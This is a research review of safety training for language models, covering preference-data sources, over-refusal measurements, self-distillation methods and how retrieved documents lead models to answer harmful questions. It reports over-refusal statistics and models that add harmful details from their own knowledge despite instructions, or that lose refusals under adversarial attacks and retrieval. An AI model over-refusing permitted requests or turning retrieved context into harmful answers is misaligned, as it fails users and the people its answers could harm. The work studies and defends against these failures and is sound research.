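If the target model writes both answers, its habits of style affect both probabilities and largely cancel in their ratio, leaving mainly the reward model's preferences. If GPT-4o writes the chosen answers, the ratio also includes every difference between the two writers. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.1, which raises the ratio to the 10th power. The odds of an answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones are then multiplied by 1,024, relative to an answer equally common in both. The effect is the same whether the answers differ in safety or only in wording.

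But the formula also amplifies refusals if GPT-4o refuses more often than the target, so a model that reached the exact minimum should be safe. The shortcut account therefore holds only if training stalls early, after the model has picked up the style but before it has learned to refuse. Shrinking updates make that plausible, but Wang and colleagues don't show that it happened. By contrast, Pan and colleagues conclude that for general tasks the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that of the rejected ones often matters little, which would favour using GPT-4o's answers.

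Across all the models and sources, the attack success rate was lowest when the pairs were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that very separable pairs lead the model to learn shortcuts, while pairs that are hard to separate provide too weak or inconsistent a signal. This explanation is hard to refute because it accounts for bad results at both extremes. Also, no judge had compared the answers in the GPT-4o pairs, so those pairs may have failed for reasons other than separability.

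Wang and colleagues then looked for the shortcut in the pairs that combine the dataset's preferred answer with one from the target. They tried removing three possible cues.

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Match the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers | 49% |
| Remove stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list markers | 60% |
| Keep only pairs whose answers GPT-4 rated equally relevant | 53% |

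None of the changes helped much, and the differences are all small enough to be sampling error. If there is a shortcut, it uses some other feature. Pairs that label the less safe answer as chosen would also explain the result, since matching the answers' lengths doesn't make the chosen one safer.

### Over-refusal and the source of the harmless answers

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) varied who wrote the training answers to harmless prompts and measured over-refusal. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. The model wrote the training refusals itself, following the ThinkSafe recipe of Lee and colleagues. In one run, training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate on the targeted requests from 9.5% to 84.8% and cut unsafe answers on three general sets of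 harmful prompts from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%.

To counter this, they added about 5,000 answers to harmless prompts. One version used answers that another model had written for SafeChain, a safety dataset. For the other version, Qwen3-8B answered almost exactly the same prompts, and a classifier called WildGuard removed any refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest after four passes through the data was much lower with the model's own answers:

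| Source of the refusals | SafeChain's harmless answers | The model's own, verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per prompt | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| One attempt, with gaps filled by refusals written for other prompts | 25.2% | 4.4% |

The swap changed both the writer and the verification, so the writer alone may not explain the result. A related comparison suggests that verification contributed little. For another set of harmless prompts, Qwen3-8B wrote the answers in both versions, and adding the WildGuard check brought no significant further improvement. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds differed by as much as 8 points on XSTest, so the 21-point drop in the second row is less likely to be due to chance than the 10-point drop in the first.

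The training method may explain the effect. At each token of a harmless answer, training penalised any difference between the trained model's next-token prediction and the starting model's, rather than teaching the model to imitate the answer. When the model had written the answers itself, the penalty applied to text it was likely to produce in response to harmless requests. SafeChain's answers were text the model might rarely produce, so a penalty on them left it freer to drift towards refusal on other text.

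The lower over-refusal came with a modest rise in unsafe answers. After twelve passes, models trained on single-attempt refusals and their own harmless answers refused 3.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 76% of the targeted political requests, averaged over two seeds. But 20.6% of their answers to the general harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 26.3% before training. Most of the wider safety gain from training on refusals alone was lost.

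The choice of prompts also mattered. López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of prompts on the same political topic, with a harmless one to answer and a harmful one to refuse. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data, with the model's own answers, cut refusals of harmless prompts in a separate set of pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The gap between the two rates grew from 59 to 84 points, so the model had become better at distinguishing the requests and was not just refusing less.

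In a similar test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, needless refusals fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 85.3% to 81.0%. Over-refusal on XSTest barely changed for either model, so the benefit seems limited to requests near the political boundary that the pairs describe. All of these results concern political persuasion, where whoever deploys the model partly decides what counts as harmful.

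Self-generated data can also leave out many of the cases on which the model most needs training if prompts without an acceptable refusal are dropped. Even with an added instruction to refuse, Qwen3-8B failed to produce an acceptable refusal on the first attempt for 19.9% of the harmful prompts. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.2%.

### When other models' answers work better

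A weak model may have few good answers of its own to learn from. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, using general instructions from UltraFeedback. They ran DPO either on the dataset's answers, which many models wrote, or on two new answers per prompt from the model being trained. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets. Sun and colleagues call the self-generated pairs on-policy, although each batch was generated in full before training on it began. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round.

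| Model | Before DPO | Other models' answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, fine-tuned only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Only Llama 3, which its developers had already trained on preferences, gained more from its own answers. The last three models score so low that differences of one or two points are weak evidence, but Zephyr's seven-point difference is substantial.

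The best source of training answers for a model can change between rounds. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained first on the dataset's answers, which came from other models, and then on its own. It reached 23.8% when both rounds used the dataset and 19.2% when both used its own answers. Llama 3 did best with its own answers in both rounds, reaching 44.5%.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the preference injection stage, the model seldom writes good answers, so it benefits from varied examples that show what people prefer. In the preference fine-tuning stage, it already writes fairly good answers, and the quality of the examples matters more. They place a model in the first stage if the preference model favors its answers over the dataset's in less than half of comparisons. At the start, Llama 3's answers won 62% of comparisons, Phi-2's won 23% and Zephyr's won 40%. Zephyr's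 share rose to 66% after a round of training on the dataset. The rule failed once, when Zephyr's answers won 58% after a round of training on its own answers but the model still gained more from the dataset.

One experiment trained Zephyr on pairs of answers written by Llama 3, to separate the effect of authorship from that of variety. These answers were better than the dataset's but less varied, because one model wrote both answers in each pair. In the first round, Zephyr reached 13.5% with Llama 3's answers, 13.7% with its own and 20.8% with the dataset's. Having many writers mattered at that stage, but whether the single writer was Zephyr or Llama 3 made almost no difference. Authorship helped only in the second round, after training on the dataset, when Zephyr's own answers added 12.5 points and Llama 3's added 8.6.

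Sun and colleagues measure variety as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair. This measure is related, but not identical, to the separability that Wang and colleagues blame for unsafe models. A strong contrast between the answers may therefore help a weak model learn to chat but let a model in safety training learn a shortcut.

The stage account has not been tested on safety, since Sun and colleagues measured neither refusals nor harmful answers. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on 50,000 SafeRLHF examples before DPO, so those models could probably already write some usable refusals. A model that almost never refuses might first need to train on refusals from other writers, but neither group tested this.

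### When the judge can't assess the model's own answers

Self-generated answers also need a judge that can assess them. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a model with half a billion parameters as a cheap annotator. They trained it on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and let it label the remaining pairs. DPO on those pairs then gave more weight to the labels about which the annotator was more confident. If the annotator's scores for the two answers differ by d, the pair's weight is

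2 · ( σ(d) − 0.5 ).

A difference of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a difference of 0.1 gives only 0.05.

This worked well on fixed pairs, so they tried the same annotator in online training, where Qwen2.5 3B wrote new answers throughout. The scores below are how often a separate reward model rated the trained model's answer higher than one from the fine-tuned model it started from, so 50% means no improvement. TL;DR is a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

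| Training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs, weak annotator | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| New answers, weak annotator | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| New answers, dedicated reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |

With the weak annotator, offline training did better than online training on both datasets, and online training made the summaries worse than before training. Confidence weighting did not cause the poor online results, since online training without it scored 56.3% and 44.1%. Online training with a dedicated reward model did far better than either method with the weak annotator. Afzali and colleagues conclude that the annotator, trained only on the dataset's answers, could not reliably judge the new ones. A plot of the answers' embeddings supports this by showing the new answers in a different region from those in the dataset.

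The size of the offline advantage is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports offline scores of 73.3% and 62.7% for the same model and method. These scores would widen offline training's lead over online training with the weak annotator, but they would still be lower than the scores from online training with the dedicated reward model.

The comparison changes both who wrote the answers and when they were written, so it is mainly evidence about judges. It agrees with the label-noise experiments of Zhang, Zhou and Cai, in which iterative DPO fell far behind DPO once the labels held very little information. Afzali and colleagues used HH-RLHF pairs, about half of which concern harmlessness, but did not count refusals or harmful answers in the online test. A weak annotator could make online safety training fail in the same way, but this has not been tested.

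## Token-by-token teaching on the model's own answers

On-policy self-distillation avoids the problem of a weak annotator because it needs no judge during training. The model answers a prompt, and a second copy of the model, which also sees an instruction such as "refuse this request", supplies a target for every token of that answer. Training moves the model's predictions towards these targets, so it learns to behave as if it had seen the instruction.

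Self-distillation compares two sets of probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each token, whereas DPO compares a chosen answer with a rejected one. Self-distillation can be done offline or online. ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses a fixed batch of the model's own answers, while a newer method, OPSA, samples fresh ones throughout training.

### How OPSA works

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, train reasoning models in a loop:

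1. The student, which is the model in training, answers prompts that the dataset marks as harmful or harmless.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads each prompt with an added instruction. For a harmful prompt, the instruction demands a short refusal with no partial help. For a harmless one, it demands a full answer without disclaimers.
3. At each token of the student's answer, both models predict the next token from the text so far.
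4. An update makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's. After two updates, the student writes new answers.

For a prompt x, an added instruction c and an answer y sampled from the student π, the loss is the sum over the tokens of y of

KL( π₀(next token | c, x, y so far) ‖ π(next token | x, y so far) ),

where π₀ is the frozen teacher. Only the teacher sees c. This divergence averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over the teacher's predictions. The main runs use the mean of this divergence and the reverse one, which averages over the student's predictions.

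Suppose the teacher gives "I" (as in "I can't help") a 90% chance of being the first word and "Sure" a 10% chance, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The loss at that token is about 1.25. If the student moves to 85% and 15%, the loss falls to about 0.01.

Unlike in GRPO, the student can learn to be safer even if all its answers to a prompt are equally unsafe, because the teacher can still favour a refusal at the first word. But the method requires a starting model that can refuse when told to.

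### The safety tax and who writes the answers

OPSA is meant to reduce the safety tax, the loss of reasoning or other ability that comes with safety training. Lee and colleagues measured this tax for several methods, including DirectRefusal, which trains on refusals with a short fixed thought in place of real reasoning. DirectRefusal cut the average reasoning score of Qwen3-0.6B from 45.0% to 40.6%, and the trained model refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

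SafeChain's 40,000 training examples contain reasoning and answers from an outside teacher, a much larger DeepSeek model. Training on them cut the same Qwen model's reasoning score to 39.9%, perhaps because the student had to imitate reasoning unlike its own. The teacher's size is not the only problem, since Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when Lee and colleagues trained it on data from a DeepSeek model of similar size. But an outside teacher doesn't always lower the reasoning score. SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's from 76.1% to 78.7%.

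ThinkSafe has the student write its own training answers, and uses a short proof to explain why this should change the model less. Let α be the probability that the starting model answers a prompt acceptably. Among distributions that contain only acceptable answers, the closest to the starting model keeps that model's acceptable answers in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the starting model is −log α, and any other distribution over acceptable answers has a larger divergence.

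For example, suppose a model gives one refusal 8% of the time, another 2% of the time, and harmful answers otherwise. If it learns to always refuse but keeps the two refusals in a 4 to 1 ratio, the divergence is 2.3. If it learns to give only the rarer refusal, the divergence is 3.9. If it learns to give only the refusal an outside teacher prefers, which it would originally have given once in a million tries, the divergence is 13.8.

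ThinkSafe doesn't quite reach this optimum on harmful prompts, because its added instruction to refuse also changes the proportions of different refusals. Lee and colleagues prove that its answers are closer to the optimum than an outside teacher's only if this distortion is small enough. Without the instruction, however, the data contain too few of the prompts that the model often answers unsafely. Lee and colleagues tested a filter from SafeChain that draws five answers per prompt and keeps the prompt only if all five are safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time. Qwen3-8B's average safety error was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on the filtered answers, and 4.5% after training with ThinkSafe. This error averages three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

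### Safety corrections cluster in the first tokens

Fu and colleagues argue that training with ThinkSafe is still inefficient because its supervised loss weights every token of an answer equally, although the first few tokens largely decide whether the model refuses. To test this, they measured how much the starting model's predictions differed from those of a teacher told to refuse, at each token of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to 500 harmful prompts.

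The divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens and had faded after about 30. Even after allowing for position, it was also large at particular tokens, including opening words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and formatting such as "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text. ThinkSafe reduced the divergence at several of the opening words but left much of it at the formatting. OPSA reduced it at both.

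The early peak is direct evidence of where a safety instruction changes this model's predictions, though it comes from one small model. The comparison with ThinkSafe is weaker evidence, because OPSA trains the model to reduce its divergence from such a teacher, so that divergence should be small after training. Early tokens dominate OPSA's updates because the teacher and the student already agree on most of the later ones. OPSA doesn't give early tokens extra weight, whereas POET in effect does by shortening the longer answer in a preference pair.

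### Choosing the teacher's instruction

A teacher model that complies with harmful requests despite its safety instruction gives the student little to learn from. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and scored each by its teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts that the frozen model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. They then trained three models with a weak, a medium and a strong instruction, using only 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of harmless ones. WildBenign is a set of harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak collection.

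| Model | Instruction | Flip rate | Harmful answers on HarmBench after training | Refusals on WildBenign after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Weak | 11.0% | 73.0% | 0.3% |
| | Medium | 71.3% | 11.4% | 24.8% |
| | Strong | 77.5% | 5.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Weak | 19.0% | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| | Medium | 58.0% | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| | Strong | 66.3% | 9.3% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Weak | 9.0% | 75.8% | 4.1% |
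| | Medium | 35.0% | 40.1% | 16.6% |
| | Strong | 54.3% | 34.7% | 16.5% |

Higher flip rates were associated with fewer harmful answers in all three models, although three instructions are a small sample for judging a selection rule. In Fu and colleagues' own figures, replacing the weak instruction with either of the others raised refusals on WildBenign by 9 to 25 points, which contradicts their report that over-refusal did not rise correspondingly. The flip rate can't show this increase because it counts only harmful prompts.

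The flip rate is useful for comparing instructions within one model, but not for comparing models. It can't exceed the share of prompts that a model answers unsafely to begin with, so a fairly safe model always has a low rate. Fu and colleagues also tried out the instructions on HarmBench, one of their final tests, so their HarmBench results may look slightly better than they should.

### OPSA, ThinkSafe and SafeChain compared

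The main comparison uses SafeChain's prompts for all three methods and trains all the weights of five models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. These are averages over the five models:

| Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Composite safety score | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 67.2 | 68.3% |
| SafeChain (outside teacher) | 41.3% | 1.6% | 74.5 | 63.8% |
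| ThinkSafe (fixed own answers) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 85.7 | 64.8% |
| OPSA (fresh own answers) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 89.7 | 67.9% |

OPSA scored 4.00 points higher than ThinkSafe on the composite safety score and 3.04 points higher on reasoning and coding. Relative to the starting models, the safety tax was 4.5 points for SafeChain, 3.5 for ThinkSafe and 0.4 for OPSA. More than half of OPSA's advantage in reasoning and coding came from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Without it, the average gain over ThinkSafe was 1.6 points. All the runs used the same random seed, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown.

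The composite score is 100 minus the unweighted average of five error rates. With OPSA, Qwen3-0.6B has harmful-answer rates of 4.42%, 18.96% and 22.88%, and over-refusal rates of 5.20% and 7.62%. These average 11.82%, so the score is 88.18. Harm has three-fifths of the weight because three of the five rates measure it.

This weighting can raise the composite score even when a model makes a trade-off that many developers would reject. Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B using only the divergence averaged over the teacher's predictions. Harmful answers fell by 3.59 points and over-refusal rose by 3.84, yet the composite score rose from 88.18 to 88.80. They kept the mixed divergence for their main runs because users notice needless refusals more than any other failure.

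The averages also hide differences between models. Each cell below gives the result for ThinkSafe, then for OPSA.

| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% → 15.4% | 14.8% → 6.4% | 44.3% → 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% → 3.9% | 4.6% → 11.9% | 67.8% → 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% → 1.9% | 8.1% → 6.2% | 83.3% → 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% → 32.3% | 13.9% → 6.3% | 57.6% → 60.9% |
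| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% → 8.8% | 8.0% → 4.1% | 71.1% → 71.8% |

On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA was much safer but refused 20.79% of the naturally worded harmless prompts in WildBenign, compared with 7.62% for ThinkSafe. OPSA still had a composite score 3.05 points higher. With equal weight on harm and over-refusal, its lead would be 1.3 points. Qwen3-8B was more harmful with OPSA on all three harm tests, but by at most one point.

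Fu and colleagues also ran four kinds of adversarial attack on each model. OPSA had the lower average attack success rate in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and attack. It did best against attacks that tamper with the start of the answer, which fits the early-token account. It did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models when attackers kept revising their prompts.

### How much of the gain comes from fresh answers

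Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's lead over ThinkSafe to on-policy training, but the methods differ in other ways too. Unlike ThinkSafe, OPSA doesn't filter out unsafe answers, and it matches the teacher's full set of predictions instead of imitating text. OPSA also instructs its teacher to be helpful on harmless prompts.

Lee and colleagues ran a closer comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, testing on-policy self-distillation and a variant of ThinkSafe. The variant kept the fixed answers but, on harmless prompts, trained the student to match the starting model's full predictions at each token.

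| Training | Average safety error | Reasoning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 hours |
| ThinkSafe with token-level targets on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 hours |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 hours |

With token-level targets, training on fixed answers gave a lower safety error than training on fresh ones and almost the same reasoning score, in less than a tenth of the time. This suggests that detailed targets matter more than fresh answers. However, the comparison doesn't directly test OPSA, because the on-policy run used a simpler refusal instruction and no instruction for harmless prompts.

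The two groups also trained different parts of the model. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. With LoRA, ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score on MATH500, a mathematics test, by about 1 point. When Fu and colleagues trained all the weights, ThinkSafe lowered the score by 13 points and OPSA lowered it by 12. Full training also made the ThinkSafe model much safer, with an average harmful-answer rate of 19% compared with 37% under LoRA. The size of the safety tax depends heavily on how much of the model is trained, and OPSA removed little of it on this test.

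### Teaching from a written policy

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a written safety policy instead of a short instruction. A strong outside model writes harmful prompts that would violate the policy, and a filter keeps the prompts where the policy changes the student's behaviour most. The student then answers these prompts and learns from the teacher's predictions, much as in OPSA. The teacher's weights also change during training, slowly following the student's.

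They tested Llama 3.2 3B and two Qwen2.5 models. The table gives averages over the three, and over-refusal includes partial refusals.

| Method | Harmful answers | XSTest over-refusal | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9% | 5.7% | 40.1% |
| Starting model with the policy in its prompt | 11.6% | 21.2% | 40.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on policy-based answers | 5.8% | 21.7% | 35.3% |
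| GRPO with a policy-based reward | 5.5% | 17.5% | 39.8% |
| PolicyAlign | 4.9% | 10.3% | 40.5% |

PolicyAlign preserved the models' knowledge and reasoning. Of the methods that made the models safer, it led to the least over-refusal, though it still nearly doubled the original rate. Training on freshly sampled answers can't fully explain the lower over-refusal, because GRPO also does this and its models over-refused much more. Supervised fine-tuning reduced knowledge and reasoning the most, but it used answers written by an outside model, which may explain part of the loss.

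PolicyAlign's student also over-refused about half as often as the starting model did when the policy was in its prompt. Wu and colleagues trained the student for only 50 steps, all on harmful prompts, so it had little chance to copy the teacher's caution about harmless ones.

### Changing only fifty tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates a teacher without any instruction. It compares the model's hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusal, then adds that direction to the teacher's hidden state during generation. The resulting teacher refuses all requests, including harmless ones.

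To keep the student from copying all of this behaviour, they restrict the loss to 50 tokens in the vocabulary. They choose these by finding the tokens whose probability rises most compared with the starting model at each position in the teacher's refusals, and keeping the 50 that come up most often. The student trains on its own answers to just 100 harmful prompts.

| Method, average over four models | Harmful answers | General ability |
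|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.1% | 67.0% |
| DPO on mixed helpfulness and safety pairs | 7.7% | 62.8% |
| BFPO | 3.2% | 66.8% |
| SafeSteer | 2.5% | 66.7% |

SafeSteer did far better than DPO, which made two of the four models more harmful. But BFPO, an offline preference method that also trains on general-purpose data, preserved the models' abilities just as well as SafeSteer and was nearly as safe. So offline preference training can make a model safer without greatly reducing its ability. SafeSteer's main advantage over BFPO is that it needs much less data.

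The main experiments don't test for over-refusal, which is a serious omission because the method's teacher refuses harmless requests. Win rates on AlpacaEval fell by 0.9 to 2.0 points on all four models. Either a few needless refusals or slightly worse answers could cause a drop of that size.

SafeSteer also complicates the view that only the first tokens matter. When Li and colleagues chose the 50 tokens from only the first position of each refusal, they got words like "I" and "Sorry". The first seven positions also gave "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful", which come from the explanation for refusing. When they instead chose tokens using the unsteered model's answers, most were line breaks and other formatting, and training on them raised Llama 3 8B's harmful-answer rate on one test from 1% to 75%.

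### Why on-policy training may forget less

Research on forgetting offers an explanation for the small safety tax of these methods. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. They tested older abilities such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO lost much less of their older abilities, even without a penalty for drift.

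The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task's prompts. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights were much poorer predictors in the image classifier.

On-policy training tends to keep this divergence small because it reweights answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward and some simplifying assumptions, on-policy training converges to the correct policy closest to the starting one. ThinkSafe's proof uses the same reasoning, that keeping the acceptable answers in their original proportions is the smallest possible change.

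They also tested whether GRPO forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. On the chemistry task, an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, an offline preference method similar to DPO, learned from both kinds and forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that training on on-policy answers is what reduces forgetting. But the offline methods used answers from other sources, so the test can't show whether the difference comes from when the answers were written or who wrote them.

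Fixed data worked as well when they were close enough to the model. In the image task, supervised training on the labels closest to the starting model's predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning produced a model that matched it.

Shenfeld and colleagues did not train models to refuse, and their tests of forgetting did not measure refusals or harmful answers. Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar training text alone doesn't determine the safety tax. STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples from a larger model, was far less predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than ThinkSafe's data, with a perplexity (the effective number of equally likely choices per token) of 7.35 compared with 1.55. Yet training on either set barely changed the model's reasoning score, which went from 64.9% to 65.0%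 with STAR-1 and to 64.4% with ThinkSafe. Perhaps 1,000 examples are too few to change the model much, however unfamiliar they are.

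## Retrieved documents and the refusal of harmful questions

Researchers mostly tested the training methods described so far on questions without retrieved documents, but many deployed systems include such documents in the prompt. Retrieval leaves a model's weights unchanged, yet it can lead the model to answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse, even when the documents are harmless. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found this in most of the eleven models they tested, which dated from 2023 and 2024.

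### Harmful questions with Wikipedia passages

The eleven models were two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3, two versions of Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Zephyr 7B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An and colleagues asked each model 5,592 harmful questions from nine datasets, including AdvBench and BeaverTails, covering 16 categories of risk. The documents came from English Wikipedia, split into about 20.5 million passages. For each question, BM25, a standard retriever that matches words, retrieved the top five passages.

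Each model answered every question in three settings, with nearly identical instructions:

- **No documents.** The model should use only its own knowledge.
- **Documents only.** The model should use only the five passages.
- **Documents and own knowledge.** The model may use both.

Llama Guard 2 judged the answers and agreed with HarmBench's own judge 85% of the time.

Unsafe answers increased greatly in eight of the eleven models when they were given retrieved documents. For Llama 3 8B, they rose from 0.3% (about 17 answers) without documents to 9.2% (about 510) with documents only. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well made almost no difference. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

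The table shows how often seven of the models gave unsafe answers. A set of five passages counts as unsafe if at least one of them contains a harmful answer to the question.

| Model | No documents | Safe set | Unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
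| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The last three models are the exceptions. Zephyr was already so unsafe that documents changed little overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed safe in all three settings and answered only about 1% of questions unsafely when it had documents. Gemma's low rates of unsafe answers are misleading because the model was bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the passages contained nothing relevant.

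### Most unsafe answers follow safe documents

Wikipedia contains some dangerous material, so the obvious suspicion is that the models were repeating it. But only 5.3% of the document sets were unsafe. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers is therefore

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%.

About 82% of the model's unsafe answers followed safe documents. Removing every unsafe set of documents would have lowered the rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to 7.9%, still far above the 0.3% without documents.

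This calculation depends on the labels. A document counted as unsafe only if both Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3 70B flagged it, and An and colleagues then corrected false alarms by hand. Some harmful documents could have been labelled safe, but they are unlikely to explain the whole increase. If sets with a missed document led to unsafe answers 31.5% of the time and truly safe sets did so 0.3% of the time, about a quarter of the "safe" sets would have to be mislabelled to account for it.

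The gap between 7.9% and 31.5% is weaker evidence about the effect of unsafe documents because the questions also differed. Most of the unsafe documents concerned malware, and Llama 3 8B was already weak on malware questions without any documents.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved documents were safe, and describe two ways such answers arise. Sometimes the model puts harmless information to a harmful use. For example, one passage said that police use GPS trackers to avoid dangerous car chases, and the model used this to give advice on escaping the police. In other cases the model adds harmful details from its own knowledge, even though it was instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues do not report how common each case is.

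They suspect that both happen because safety training mostly uses questions without documents. Summarising sources differs from anything in that training, so the model may treat a question with relevant sources as acceptable and answer as helpfully as it can. Even one document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents generally led to more unsafe answers.

### Separating the answer from the topic

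The passages in this experiment came from a real retriever, so their usefulness varied from question to question. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves to separate two explanations for harmful answers. According to the content explanation, a model gives harmful answers because the documents contain them. According to the context explanation, added text makes the model more willing to answer, and the model can supply the harmful details itself.

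They tested every question in four conditions:

- **No documents.**
- **Answer present.** The model gets one Wikipedia article that contains all or part of the harmful answer.
- **Same topic.** It usually gets three related articles that do not contain the answer.
- **Random.** It usually gets three articles on harmless subjects, such as birds or gardens.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and the main test uses 346 of these questions, covering 20 kinds of harm. GPT-4.1-mini checked the documents. In the answer-present condition, 57.8% of the articles answered the question fully and the rest answered it partly. The test included five open models, which were instructed to use only the documents whenever they had any.

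The table shows accuracy on the harmful questions, meaning the share of responses that gave at least part of the specific information in a reference answer. Higher accuracy is therefore worse. Claude Opus 4.7 judged accuracy and agreed with human annotators on at least 95% of a sample.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
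| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave far more of the requested information when a retrieved document contained it. A low score without documents can therefore reflect missing information as well as caution. Llama 3.1 8B may have lacked the information to answer most of these questions, and when an article supplied the answer, the model's response included at least part of it 41.3% of the time.

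Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harm separately from accuracy, using a majority vote of three safety classifiers. Harm rates were generally lower than accuracy rates. Some accurate answers described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and the classifiers passed them, in some cases probably wrongly. Other answers gave the information but added that it was for educational purposes only.

An answer can also be harmful without being accurate, if the model gives dangerous advice that differs from the reference answer. This matters most for Qwen 2.5 7B. Same-topic documents barely changed its accuracy, from 15.9% to 17.3%, but clearly raised its rate of harmful answers. In one case the model wrote that the documents did not contain the information, and then gave instructions from what it had learned in training.

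Every model did worst on both harm and accuracy when the documents contained the answer, which supports the content explanation. The same-topic documents test the context explanation. Compared with no documents, they clearly increased harm for Qwen and slightly increased it for Phi-4, but harm was about the same or lower for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. All five models were safest with random documents.

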